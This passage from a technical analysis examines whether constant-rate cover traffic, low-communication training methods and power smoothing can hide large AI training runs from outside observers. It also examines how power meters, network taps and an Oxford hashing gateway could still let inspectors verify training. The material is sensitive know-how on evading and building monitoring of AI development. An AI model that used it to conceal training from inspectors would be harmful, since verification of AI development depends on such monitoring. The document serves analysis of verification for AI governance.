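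A private fibre between data centres is a very different setting. In both experiments, the observer could follow each device separately, while a tunnel combines the traffic of thousands of GPUs. The devices exchanged megabytes after several passes over their data, whereas North and South exchange hundreds of gigabytes at every step. The experiments also relied on labelled examples, and collecting these for a large training job would require a similar cluster or a good simulation. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would be of limited use, since an observer could safely guess that a frontier lab was training a transformer. The observer would learn more by distinguishing a dense model from a mixture of experts, or initial training from reinforcement learning, but neither experiment tested this.

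In a separate test, Shuvo and colleagues jammed the uploads of a single device while the others waited for its update. Rounds that normally took 44 seconds took 243 on average. This result probably does carry over, because in any job that waits for every participant, disturbing one connection delays all the others. An observer may be able to see that delay on links they haven't disturbed.

### Synchronising less often

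Some methods let each site train alone for many steps between exchanges. DiLoCo, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, can go up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. At 30 seconds per step, North and South would synchronise about once every four hours, and their average traffic would fall from 181 gigabits per second to 0.36. An observer could no longer see individual steps, but each exchange would still be about the size of the model. In INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, computers trained alone for about 38 minutes and then synchronised for 7 minutes.

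A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, synchronises different parts of the model at different times while training continues, which replaces one large burst of traffic with a series of smaller ones. It also sends 4-bit numbers, so the traffic is lighter as well as smoother before anyone adds padding or dummy packets.

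## Can constant-rate cover traffic hide the transfers of AI training?

Training traffic suits a constant-rate link in one respect, because the operator knows in advance where the data will go and roughly how much there will be. The difficulty is filling the link between exchanges. Lee and colleagues at Microsoft Research have run real AI jobs over constant-rate traffic, but only between two machines, so its performance in a large training run can only be estimated by calculation.

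### A network card that keeps its own schedule

Lee and colleagues designed IOValve for customers who rent computers to process confidential data and don't trust the software they have to run on them. Training software has so many components that one of them might be malicious. Even if a malicious component can send only encrypted traffic, it could leak a secret by sending slightly faster for a 1 and slightly slower for a 0. Protection is harder here than on the link between North and South, because software on the rented computers can deliberately signal to the observer.

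The system relies on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and memory. The DPU is the computer's only network connection, and it ignores configuration commands from that computer, called the host. Data travels between two hosts as follows:

1. Software on the sending host puts data in a buffer in the host's memory.
2. The sending DPU checks the buffer at regular intervals and copies any new data into its own memory.
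3. At fixed intervals, the DPU sends one encrypted message of a fixed size. It pads the message if there is too little data, and sends a dummy if there is none or the receiver has no room.
4. The receiving DPU copies real data into its host's memory. Dummies go to an area of the DPU's memory that nothing reads.

An ordinary network card reads outgoing data straight from the host's memory, so it has to wait when other programs are using that memory heavily. A DPU in this system sends only from its own memory, which the host can't reach. If the host is slow to supply data, the DPU sends a dummy packet on time instead.

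Each DPU opens one connection to each partner machine at startup and keeps it open until the system shuts down. A 350-line plugin links the system to NCCL, Nvidia's library for communication between GPUs, so training programs run unchanged.

Lee and colleagues considered schemes that adapt to the traffic, such as NetShaper, but judged the schemes' statistical guarantees hard to uphold against malicious software. They also expected a constant rate to waste little bandwidth on GPU exchanges, which are nearly uniform in size.

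### Can a busy host disturb the timing?

Lee and colleagues sent 64-byte messages to a second host and measured the round-trip time 1,000 times in each condition. They did this with the second host idle, and with all its processor cores putting as much load as possible on its memory or on PCIe, the connection between the host and its cards.

| Load on the host | Card uses the host's memory | Card uses its own memory |
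|---|---|---|
| Memory | 44% slower (6.06 to 8.75 microseconds) | 0.7% slower (7.04 to 7.09 microseconds) |
| PCIe | 20% slower | 0.85% slower |

They also compared the full sets of times using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. With the host's memory, it was 1 for memory load and 0.997 for PCIe load. With the DPU's own memory, it fell to 0.069 and 0.09.

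Those two values are small but probably not zero. If the measurements are independent, chance alone would produce a value above 0.061 only about one time in 20, and above 0.09 less than one time in 1,000. An observer with a single measurement would identify a busy host about 54% of the time, little better than guessing. But if the difference at 0.09 were stable, about 700 measurements would raise that to 99%. A slow drift in the equipment between tests could also explain the difference.

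Lee and colleagues also ran the test without the fixed schedule, to expose any effect of the load that other delays might hide. The test therefore supports sending from separate memory, but doesn't show how evenly the complete system spaces its messages. Software on the DPU's processor keeps the schedule, and the same processor manages the copying of real data. Fu and colleagues found their leak in this kind of arrangement, so checking for one here would require recording the complete system's traffic while the host is busy and while it is idle.

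### Why fine-tuning barely slowed down

The constant rate made the network much slower but had little effect on the jobs that used it.

| Measurement | Effect of the constant rate |
|---|---|
| Delay of one message | 77.4% to 2.8 times higher |
| Raw throughput | 16.8% to 39.1% lower |
| Fine-tuning Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | 2.1% to 4.1% longer |
| Batch inference with Llama 3 8B, highest output | 1.4% lower |
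| Training a small model for molecular simulation | 3.4% longer |
| Fine-tuning a larger molecular model | 5.1% longer |

The delay rises because data is copied three times on its way between hosts instead of once. Small exchanges are affected most, since every message takes up 256 kibibytes even if it contains less data. For exchanges under 2 megabytes, the loss of throughput was far greater than the table shows. Above 30 megabytes, the loss was between 18.7% and 39.1%.

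Fine-tuning avoided most of this because the machines spent nearly all their time calculating. Each had a single Tesla P40, a GPU that Nvidia released in 2016. Suppose that a job spends 95 minutes calculating and 5 minutes waiting for the network. A 39% fall in throughput increases the wait to 8.2 minutes, so the job takes 3.2% longer, which is within the measured range. If the GPUs were ten times faster, the calculation would take 9.5 minutes but the wait for the network would still be 5, so the same fall in throughput would make the job 22% longer.

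The fine-tuning method, QLoRA, also produced little gradient data, because it freezes the original model and trains only a small set of added parameters. Training a model from scratch produces a gradient for every parameter, so the test provides little evidence about gradient synchronisation at full size.

Distance would cause another problem. One 100-gigabit cable joined the two machines directly, and the DPU waits for an acknowledgement of each real message before sending the next. On a link like NVIDIA's between Chicago and Ashburn, with a round trip of 21 milliseconds, that allows

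$$\frac{256 \times 1{,}024 \times 8}{0.021} \approx 100 \text{ million bits per second}$$

of real data, and dummies would fill the other 99.9% of a 100-gigabit link. A revised protocol could keep many messages in transit at once, as most long-distance protocols do.

A large cluster would also have to limit which machines exchange constant streams. If 1,000 machines each kept a constant stream to all the others, a machine with a 100-gigabit-per-second network card could give each stream only 0.1 gigabits per second. Between sites, it makes more sense to combine the traffic first and protect the shared link.

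### A run across 23 sites

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* estimates the network needed for a far larger training run. In this hypothetical run, 23 sites near gas power plants in the eastern United States use 10 gigawatts to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre connects the sites. Each step processes 1.1 billion tokens in about 4.8 seconds, so the run's roughly 1.8 million steps take about 100 days.

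The sites use data parallelism and exchange the full gradient at every step. Epoch AI chose this as a stress test, and notes that much of the computing in a real project would go to work that needs less communication. At 16 bits per value, the gradient comes to

$$72 \times 10^{12} \times 16 = 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits},$$

or 1.15 petabits. A petabit is a million gigabits. The exchange goes around the ring in both directions at once, so each link carries about one gradient's worth of data each way. With 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, this takes 0.19 seconds, plus 24 milliseconds for light to travel around the ring.

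Epoch AI picked this rate to keep the exchange within 5% of the calculation time, even if the GPUs do no other work during the exchange. If the link were only encrypted, an observer would see a burst of about a fifth of a second followed by nearly five seconds of silence, repeated 1.8 million times. To hide the bursts, the sites would have to fill the silence with cover traffic. Over a full step of 5.02 seconds, the link could carry 30.1 petabits each way, but the gradient takes up only 1.15 petabits, so the other 96% would be cover traffic.

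### Choosing a lower rate

A slower link needs less cover, but each exchange takes longer. Let $R$ be the rate in petabits per second. If the sites stop calculating during the exchange, the length of a step in seconds and the share of cover traffic are

$$T = 4.8 + \frac{1.152}{R} + 0.024, \qquad 1 - \frac{1.152}{RT}.$$

The table also gives the share of cover traffic if the exchange overlaps completely with the calculation, so that a step always takes 4.8 seconds. The figures for both cases exclude headers and assume that the link carries only gradients and that all sites finish calculating together.

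| Rate each way | Extra training time, no overlap | Cover, no overlap | Cover, full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 Pb/s | 4.5% | 96.2% | 96.0% |
| 3 Pb/s | 8.5% | 92.6% | 92.0% |
| 1 Pb/s | 24.5% | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.5 Pb/s | 48.5% | 67.7% | 52.0% |
| 0.24 Pb/s | 100.5% | 50.1% | 0% |

Lowering the rate is a poor choice if calculation and data transfer don't overlap. At 0.24 petabits per second, the run takes 200 days instead of 100, and half the traffic is still cover because the link has no real data to send while the GPUs calculate.

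Real training falls between the two cases. Li and colleagues report that with Meta's layer-by-layer exchange, only the first layer's communication can't overlap with calculation. The backward pass, in which the GPUs calculate the gradient, typically takes about two-thirds of a step, or 3.2 seconds here. Sending the gradient in that time requires 0.36 petabits per second. At that constant rate, a third of the traffic would be cover.

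That figure is optimistic if each site processes its share of the batch in several portions. The gradient is then complete only during the last portion's backward pass, which leaves less time to send it. To spread the exchange over the whole step, the sites would have to start each step before receiving the result of the previous one, and so train with slightly outdated parameters.

A link with no dummy traffic also isn't practical. If a training step ran late, the gateway would need dummy packets to fill the gap. The link would also have no room for checkpoints. By the ratio used earlier for a 340-billion-parameter model, a checkpoint of this model would be about a petabyte. At 6 petabits per second, it could replace dummy traffic and reach the next site in about a second and a half, without visibly changing the traffic on the link.

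### Why cover is cheap on dedicated fibre

Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. That is less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, which is about $90 billion. The computers would cost another $150 billion.

Most of the cost of laying fibre is digging. For each kilometre, burying the cable costs about $53,000, while the 120 fibre pairs needed for 6 petabits per second cost only about $6,700. At 0.24 petabits per second, five pairs would be enough, and each site would need about 10 switches instead of 240. By Epoch AI's prices, the lower capacity would save roughly $145 million. But if transfers don't overlap with computation, the slower link would double the time that $240 billion of buildings and computers take to finish training.

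The sites would therefore want a fast link even if they had nothing to hide. Once the link exists, sending dummy packets between exchanges needs no extra fibre or switches. Based on the switch measurements described earlier, keeping 60,000 100-gigabit-per-second ports busy would take less than 180 kilowatts at each end of a link, while the smallest site uses about 300 megawatts.

Epoch AI's total is probably too low, because it doesn't include optical transceivers. With transceivers that each run at 800 gigabits per second, each link would need 7,500 at each end, or 345,000 for the whole ring. At an illustrative $10,000 each, they would cost $3.45 billion, just under 4% of the cost of the data centres. The sites would need the same transceivers to send gradients at this speed even without cover traffic.

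If the user instead paid for capacity by volume, filling one of these links would cost $648 million a day in each direction at the earlier illustrative price of one cent per gigabyte. That is more than it would cost to build Epoch AI's whole network. Sending the gradients alone would cost about $26 million a day, so nobody would attempt this run on metered capacity even without cover traffic.

The 340-billion-parameter model that North and South train over their 800-gigabit link is a more realistic case. Sending its gradients would cost about $19,600 a day in each direction. Filling the rest of the link with cover traffic would raise this to $86,400, which would add $13.4 million over 100 days for both directions.

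On a shared network, cover traffic also takes capacity from other users. Epoch AI compares its 6-petabit link with MAREA, a transatlantic cable that can carry 200 terabits per second. The link would fill 30 such cables, and 29 of them would carry almost nothing but dummy packets.

### How much equipment it takes

The whole stream has to pass through equipment that encrypts it and fills the gaps with dummy packets. The table shows how many units each end of a link would need.

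| Equipment | Speed of one unit | Units for 6 Pb/s | Units for 0.24 Pb/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethernet encryptor with a documented constant-rate mode | 10 Gb/s | 600,000 | 24,000 |
| Encryptor as fast as the KG-142 | 100 Gb/s | 60,000 | 2,400 |
| Network card in an AI server | 400 Gb/s | 15,000 | 600 |
| Optical channel | 800 Gb/s | 7,500 | 300 |

Viasat's KG-142 takes up one slot in an equipment rack, and a standard rack has 42. With two links, each site on the ring would need 120,000 encryptors, which would fill about 2,860 racks. The smallest site in Epoch AI's plan has only about 1,530 racks of AI computers. Packet encryptors at this speed are therefore impractical, whether or not they can send at a constant rate.

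Using the servers' own network cards, as Lee and colleagues did, would avoid the extra racks. Each AI rack in Epoch AI's plan has 72 ports that each run at 400 gigabits per second, so the smallest site has about 110,000 ports. Two full links would take up 30,000 of them. But the site also needs those ports for its internal traffic, and Lee and colleagues tested their system at only a quarter of the ports' speed. Switches between the servers and the fibre could disturb the timing again.

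Optical channels already transmit continuously, so they need no separate devices if the transceivers or the equipment around them can encrypt both filler and data at 800 gigabits per second. For a link of this size, the optical layer is the only plausible place to hide the traffic.

### Training methods that need little cover

Hiding the transfers of Streaming DiLoCo, described earlier, would take much less cover traffic. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) simulated it for models with 1, 10 and 100 billion parameters. It needed 1 to 5 gigabits per second between sites to keep the GPUs calculating 95% of the time, while ordinary data parallelism needed 100 to 300. They also mention, but didn't test, an extreme version that would send randomly chosen parameters as a "constant bitstream".

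*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) comes close to an even flow. It divides the model into 24 fragments and works as follows:

1. At every step, each site sends one fragment to a central program called the syncer, which combines the sites' versions.
2. The sites carry on training while this happens.
3. About two steps later, each site receives the combined fragment and replaces its own copy.
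4. After 24 steps, every fragment has had its turn and the cycle starts again.

Earlier versions built fragments from whole layers. If a model had fewer layers than a cycle had steps, some steps sent nothing, which made the traffic uneven. The newer version sorts smaller pieces of the model into fragments of nearly equal size, except for one that is much larger because it holds the embedding layer, which turns tokens into lists of numbers. Without cover traffic, an observer might see a larger transfer every 24 steps.

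Hiding these transfers takes a modest amount of cover traffic. If the largest fragment is twice the average size and has to arrive within one step, half the link's traffic is cover. The training method also tolerates the delay that a constant rate adds, since a fragment has about two steps to arrive.

Applied to Epoch AI's model, the same method would send 48 terabits per step over each link. Spreading them over 4.8 seconds would require 10 terabits per second instead of 240. A hundred encryptors as fast as the KG-142 could carry that. Sending 4-bit values would reduce the rate to 2.5 terabits per second. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, 4-bit values raised the error by only 0.09%, but 2-bit values raised it by 32%.

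The link would need spare capacity for failures. A site that returns after a long absence has to fetch the model and its running averages, which together are three times the model's size. Fetching them within 24 steps without holding up the run takes about four times the link's normal rate, or 40 terabits per second in this example. Dummy packets would fill the spare capacity the rest of the time, so an observer wouldn't see the site return.

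This extrapolation goes far beyond the evidence. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares the quality of its models with that of ordinarily trained models only up to 9 billion parameters, where the results are about equal. The largest model it tested had 12 billion parameters, and Epoch AI's model has 6,000 times as many.

At the tested model size, though, existing equipment could already hide the traffic. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports training the 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions using 2 to 5 gigabits per second. A 10-gigabit encryptor with a constant-rate mode is fast enough to carry that. At one cent per gigabyte, a stream of 5 gigabits per second costs $540 a day in each direction, so even capacity billed by the gigabyte is affordable.

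### Which links could do it

The table compares exchanging the full gradient at every step of a very large run with methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo.

| Type of link | Full gradient at every step | One fragment per step |
|---|---|---|
| Own fibre, optical encryption | feasible if the equipment encrypts its filler | feasible |
| Own fibre, packet encryptors | feasible at hundreds of gigabits per second, impractical at petabits | feasible |
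| Leased circuit with reserved capacity | feasible if the lease covers the full rate | feasible |
| Company network shared with other traffic | costly, unless other transfers can use the tunnel | probably feasible |
| Capacity paid for by volume | prohibitive | affordable at the sizes tested so far |

An organisation that leases a circuit has to pay for enough capacity to send data at a constant rate without slowing training. An ordinary business internet connection isn't enough for the first method. Epoch AI calculates that such a connection, at 10 gigabits per second with a 100-millisecond delay, could send the gradient of a model with only 560 million parameters in one second.

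Constant-rate cover traffic is harder to judge on a company's shared network. Li and colleagues report that the links between Meta's buildings have between a third and an eighth of the capacity that full-speed communication would need. Links with less spare capacity have less idle time to fill with dummy packets, but also less room for a tunnel that always sends at the same rate.

### Hiding the rhythm but not the size of the link

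A constant stream can hide when each exchange happens, how much data it contains and whether a training run is under way, as long as the rate stays the same before, during and after the run. It can't hide the rate itself, because an observer with access to the fibre could measure the speed of each channel and count how many are lit.

An observer can learn little about the model from the rate. In 4.8 seconds, a 6-petabit link could carry the 16-bit gradient of a model with 1,800 trillion parameters, 25 times as many as Epoch AI's model has. A link with no spare capacity would reveal more. If an observer guessed that the operator had bought just enough for one gradient per step, a rate of 0.24 petabits per second would suggest 15 trillion parameters for each second a step takes. But because the observer doesn't know how long a step takes, the model could have 72 trillion parameters and 4.8-second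 steps, or 150 trillion and 10-second steps.

But a link of several petabits per second between two sites would stand out, since few other jobs could use it. Sending at a constant rate would hide the progress of the training run, but an observer could still guess the link's purpose from its size. Reducing the traffic hides that purpose better than adding cover traffic does. At 10 terabits per second, the link needs only 13 of the 64 channels on one pair of fibres, which wouldn't look unusual between two large data centres.

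## What would still show that a site is training a model?

Suppose North and South train their 340-billion-parameter model over an 800-gigabit link, and constant-rate traffic completely hides the real traffic. An observer can still find out that the link exists, where it ends and how much it can carry. The sites' electricity use may reveal more, because the GPUs' power draw rises and falls with each training step.

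### What capacity can and can't show

A link's capacity is an upper limit on its real traffic. If North and South had only a 10-gigabit link, one 680-gigabyte gradient would take nine minutes to cross, so an observer could rule out a full exchange every 30 seconds. An 800-gigabit link rules out much less, but the observer can consider what other uses would need that much capacity.

Running a finished model for customers takes far less network capacity than training one. For a 671-billion-parameter model, *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* estimates that each group of machines holding a copy exchanges about 100 gigabytes per second with the others during training, but needs only about 1 megabyte per second to serve customers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, in the worst case, a site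 with 100,000 GPUs serving text at full speed would send 320 gigabits per second if it wrapped every token in 200 bytes of labels. At two bytes per token, it would send 3.2 gigabits per second. That traffic also goes to customers, not to another data centre. A private 800-gigabit-per-second link between two sites full of GPUs therefore suggests training but doesn't prove it.

Any change to a constant rate reveals something, and that includes upgrades. If North and South light three more channels and go from 800 gigabits to 3.2 terabits per second, an observer with a tap can guess that the operator expects more traffic than the old link could carry. The link alone doesn't show whether the reason is a larger model, faster GPUs or a second job, but the date may help, for instance if a new building full of GPUs opened the same month.

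A new route also shows which site is joining the network, and people with no access to the fibre can see the digging. The operator can hide later upgrades cheaply by lighting more channels than it needs from the start. Digging extra routes to hide the real ones would be much more expensive. At Epoch AI's price of $53,000 per kilometre, 1,000 kilometres of unneeded trench would cost $53 million.

### How training shows up in a site's power

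During each step, the GPUs calculate at close to full power, then drop towards idle while they wait for the network. They all wait at the same time, so the dips add up across the site. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a study of these swings at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, reports that they can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts. In the training job measured, most of the variation was between 0.2 and 3 hertz, or cycles of a third of a second to five seconds.

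Other estimates are similar. Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026), in *EasyRider*, give the example of a 50,000-GPU job that draws 35 megawatts while calculating and 7 while communicating. In a power trace from a commercial rack, the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) calculates a swing of 66.7 megawatts for 100,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs, based on a 600-watt difference between a busy GPU and an idle one and a 10% loss in the power supply.

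A constant-rate link can make the dips longer. If North sends its gradient only after finishing the calculation, halving the link's rate to save on cover traffic lengthens its GPUs' wait from 6.8 seconds to 13.6. Sending during the calculation shortens the dips, but Choukse and colleagues say most such jobs still have a significant wait at the end of each step.

The electricity company is best placed to detect training. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes the same pattern appearing in the rack, then the data centre, then the connection to the grid. Grid operators also have sensors called phasor measurement units, which typically report the state of the grid 30 or 60 times a second. According to *Measurement Adequacy for Monitoring Data Center Oscillations* (Chatterjee, Follum and colleagues, 2026), these units measure swings well between about 0.1 and 2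 hertz, which covers much of the range for training. The units' filters weaken faster swings, so measuring those requires instruments that record the full electrical waveform.

People outside the site might also detect the power swings that training causes. Choukse and colleagues warn that these swings can make lights flicker, so a voltage recorder in a nearby building might pick them up, but they didn't test this.

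*Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) cites grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centres to oscillations near 1 hertz. But oscillations from a large site can also have causes other than training. Yazdanpanah (2025) lists two that the Texas grid operator recorded from large loads in 2024, one of about 40 megawatts and one of about 50 megawatts at 23 hertz, which is far faster than training steps repeat. ESIG, a grid-industry group, lists backup power equipment as another possible cause.

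### Recognising training from a power meter

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for a meter on a site's power supply. Looking for one exact frequency doesn't work well because the length of a step drifts. A slight drift of 0.1 hertz cut the detection rate of a simple test from 98% to 59%. Their detector follows the drift instead:

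1. It cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second pieces.
2. For each piece, it measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz.
3. It finds the strongest path through the pieces that doesn't jump far from one frequency to another.
4. It reports training if the path's score is higher than 99% of scores from sites mainly serving customers.

In simulations where the operator wasn't trying to hide, the detector caught at least 96% of training runs from a single five-minute recording. The meter needs to take only two readings per second. A 1% false-alarm rate would mean about three false alarms a day, since a day has 288 five-minute periods. Combining the periods reduced this to three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days.

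Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real site. Published studies support their model of training power, but they built the model of customer traffic themselves. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) supports the basic distinction, stating that running finished models doesn't create electrical patterns similar to those of training. The detector also looks only for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss North's 30-second steps unless they contain a faster rhythm. Searching for slower cycles would require longer pieces than the current 16 seconds, which is too short for even one of North's steps.

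Even a correct detection shows only that something at the site repeats regularly. Kimpson and colleagues found that the power controls of a single GPU produced a cycle of 0.31 to 0.45 hertz.

### Smoothing power is like padding a link

Operators already smooth these swings to protect the grid, so smooth power use is not a sign that an operator is hiding something. Choukse and colleagues explain that repeated swings can match the natural frequencies of turbine shafts or long power lines, and so damage equipment or destabilise the grid. In May 2026, NERC, the North American grid watchdog, issued its highest-level alert about computing loads, as Cuthrell (2026) reported in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*.

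The table compares the main methods with their nearest equivalents on a link. The first cost in the table comes from Choukse and colleagues and from *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026), an operator's account of its own site.

| Method | Equivalent on a link | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Dummy calculations | dummy packets | real work slows by less than 3% or 5%, plus wasted energy |
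| Minimum power level for each GPU | padding small packets to a minimum size | 10.5% more energy in a simulation |
| Batteries in or near the racks | a queue that spreads out bursts | batteries, converters and small energy losses |

In the 100-megawatt cluster, dummy calculations run all the time and can draw nearly 800 watts per GPU. They use hardly any memory, and the program cuts them back when they slow down, since that suggests real work needs the processor. With these calculations running, the training pulses disappeared from the site's power readings.

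A minimum power level hides less. Choukse and colleagues simulated a minimum of 90% of a GPU's rated power, the highest minimum that NVIDIA's GB200 allows. Brief peaks can reach 110%, so power can still vary by a fifth of the rated level.

Batteries charge while the GPUs wait and discharge while the GPUs calculate, which avoids deliberately wasting energy. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype that combines a battery with electrical filters to smooth the fastest changes. When the rack's power dropped by 80% within milliseconds, its draw from the grid fell gradually over tens of seconds.

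Smoothing a site's power draw by wasting energy takes far more power than sending dummy packets. At a 300-megawatt site, wasting 10.5% takes about 31 megawatts, while keeping the ports busy on even the 6-petabit link described earlier takes less than 0.2 megawatts.

Smoothing also leaves the site's total power use visible, just as padding leaves the link's rate visible. Smoothing only has to make changes gradual enough for the grid, so an observer may still see power use fall when a run ends. To hide that drop, the site would have to use as much power between runs as during them. For the 50,000-GPU job, this would take an extra 28 megawatts, or about $40,000 of electricity a day at an illustrative $60 per megawatt-hour, unless the GPUs had other useful work.

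### Why consent changes what a monitor can see

Padding protects a developer from spies who could otherwise follow a training run in detail, but it also makes it harder for other governments to check remotely whether a site is training a model. This matters for proposed international agreements to limit such training. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that such agreements are unlikely to succeed unless each side can verify what the other is doing.

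The two interests conflict less than they seem to. A spy wants the details that padding hides best, while an inspector first wants to know whether large-scale training is happening at all. Capacity and power may partly show that, and an inspector who has the operator's consent isn't limited to what can be observed from outside the site.

Even if perfect padding hides everything from an outside listener, a monitor between the servers and the encryptor captures the traffic before it is padded. Similarly, Kimpson and colleagues suggest that if batteries smooth a site's power load, an inspector can put a meter between the batteries and the GPUs, where the swings are still visible.

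Where the monitor sits also affects simpler checks. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* suggests a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between groups of machines, which is enough for serving customers but not for ordinary large-scale training. If an inspector measured traffic after padding, dummy packets alone could push a site that only served customers over the limit. Inspectors could avoid this by counting bytes before padding or by limiting the capacity of the equipment, which dummy packets can't exceed either.

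Cankaya estimates that monitoring the connections out of a data centre would cost less than 0.01% of the data centre's price, because relatively little traffic leaves the building. Monitoring the optical connections inside would cost roughly 0.2% to 1.5% of that price.

### The Oxford gateway

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues published a detailed design for such a monitor through Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. It records hashes, which are short codes computed from data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the data. Outgoing traffic passes through the gateway as follows:

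1. A server sends a packet to the gateway, which sits inside the point where the site encrypts its traffic.
2. The gateway replaces header fields that could carry a hidden message, such as port numbers and starting sequence numbers.
3. It holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule.
4. It computes a hash of the contents of one or more packets and sends only the hash to the inspector, over a separate fibre.
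5. The packet continues to the encryptor and leaves the site.

The operator keeps the original data. Later, the inspector picks a hash, and the operator sends the matching records to a secure facility both sides have agreed on. The facility repeats the calculation that the operator says produced the data and checks that the hash matches. The inspector doesn't see the data. If the site encrypts traffic between its own machines, the gateway can hash the encrypted packets, and the operator keeps the keys for later checks.

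Neither side has to trust the other's processors. An optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything sent to the inspector, so the operator can confirm that it contains only correct hashes. Both sides contribute to the random numbers for the headers. Each commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two bit by bit with XOR, so the result is random if either number is.

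The fixed schedule prevents the operator from using timing to send out the results of undeclared work. Holding packets for 10 milliseconds isn't enough by itself, because up to 625,000 small packets fit into that time on a 100-gigabit link, and the operator could encode about 19 bits in the number sent. The design also fixes how many packets each connection sends in each period, and in what order. This produces a constant-rate stream, used here to reassure an inspector. The site can still add its own encryption and padding afterwards to keep out spies.

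An inspector could work out the contents of a very short message from its hash. A language model chooses each token from about 200,000 possibilities, so the inspector could hash every possible one-token message and see which hash matches. The researchers suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message, or computing each hash over about 100 packets.

By one estimate, an operator using 100,000 GPUs to serve customers would need to store up to 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. That is less than 1% of the cost of the data centre.

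Nobody has built the complete gateway. The team's software simulation ran at only 39 megabits per second, although other researchers have built devices that clean up packet headers at 100 gigabits per second. The design also assumes that the site has no other way to send data out, and inspectors would have to check that separately.

Its cost estimates are for sites that serve customers, and a training link carries much more data. The gateway's delay of 10 to 100 milliseconds would probably be acceptable, since gradient exchange can tolerate several hundred. Storage is harder because North alone would send almost 2 petabytes of gradients a day, enough to fill 70 of the 28-terabyte drives used in the estimate, at a cost of €35,000. Under Cankaya's account of network taps, an operator may keep only enough information to reconstruct the data. For North, that could mean checkpoints and a record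 of the training text, but the hashes would match only if repeating a step produced a bit-for-bit identical gradient.
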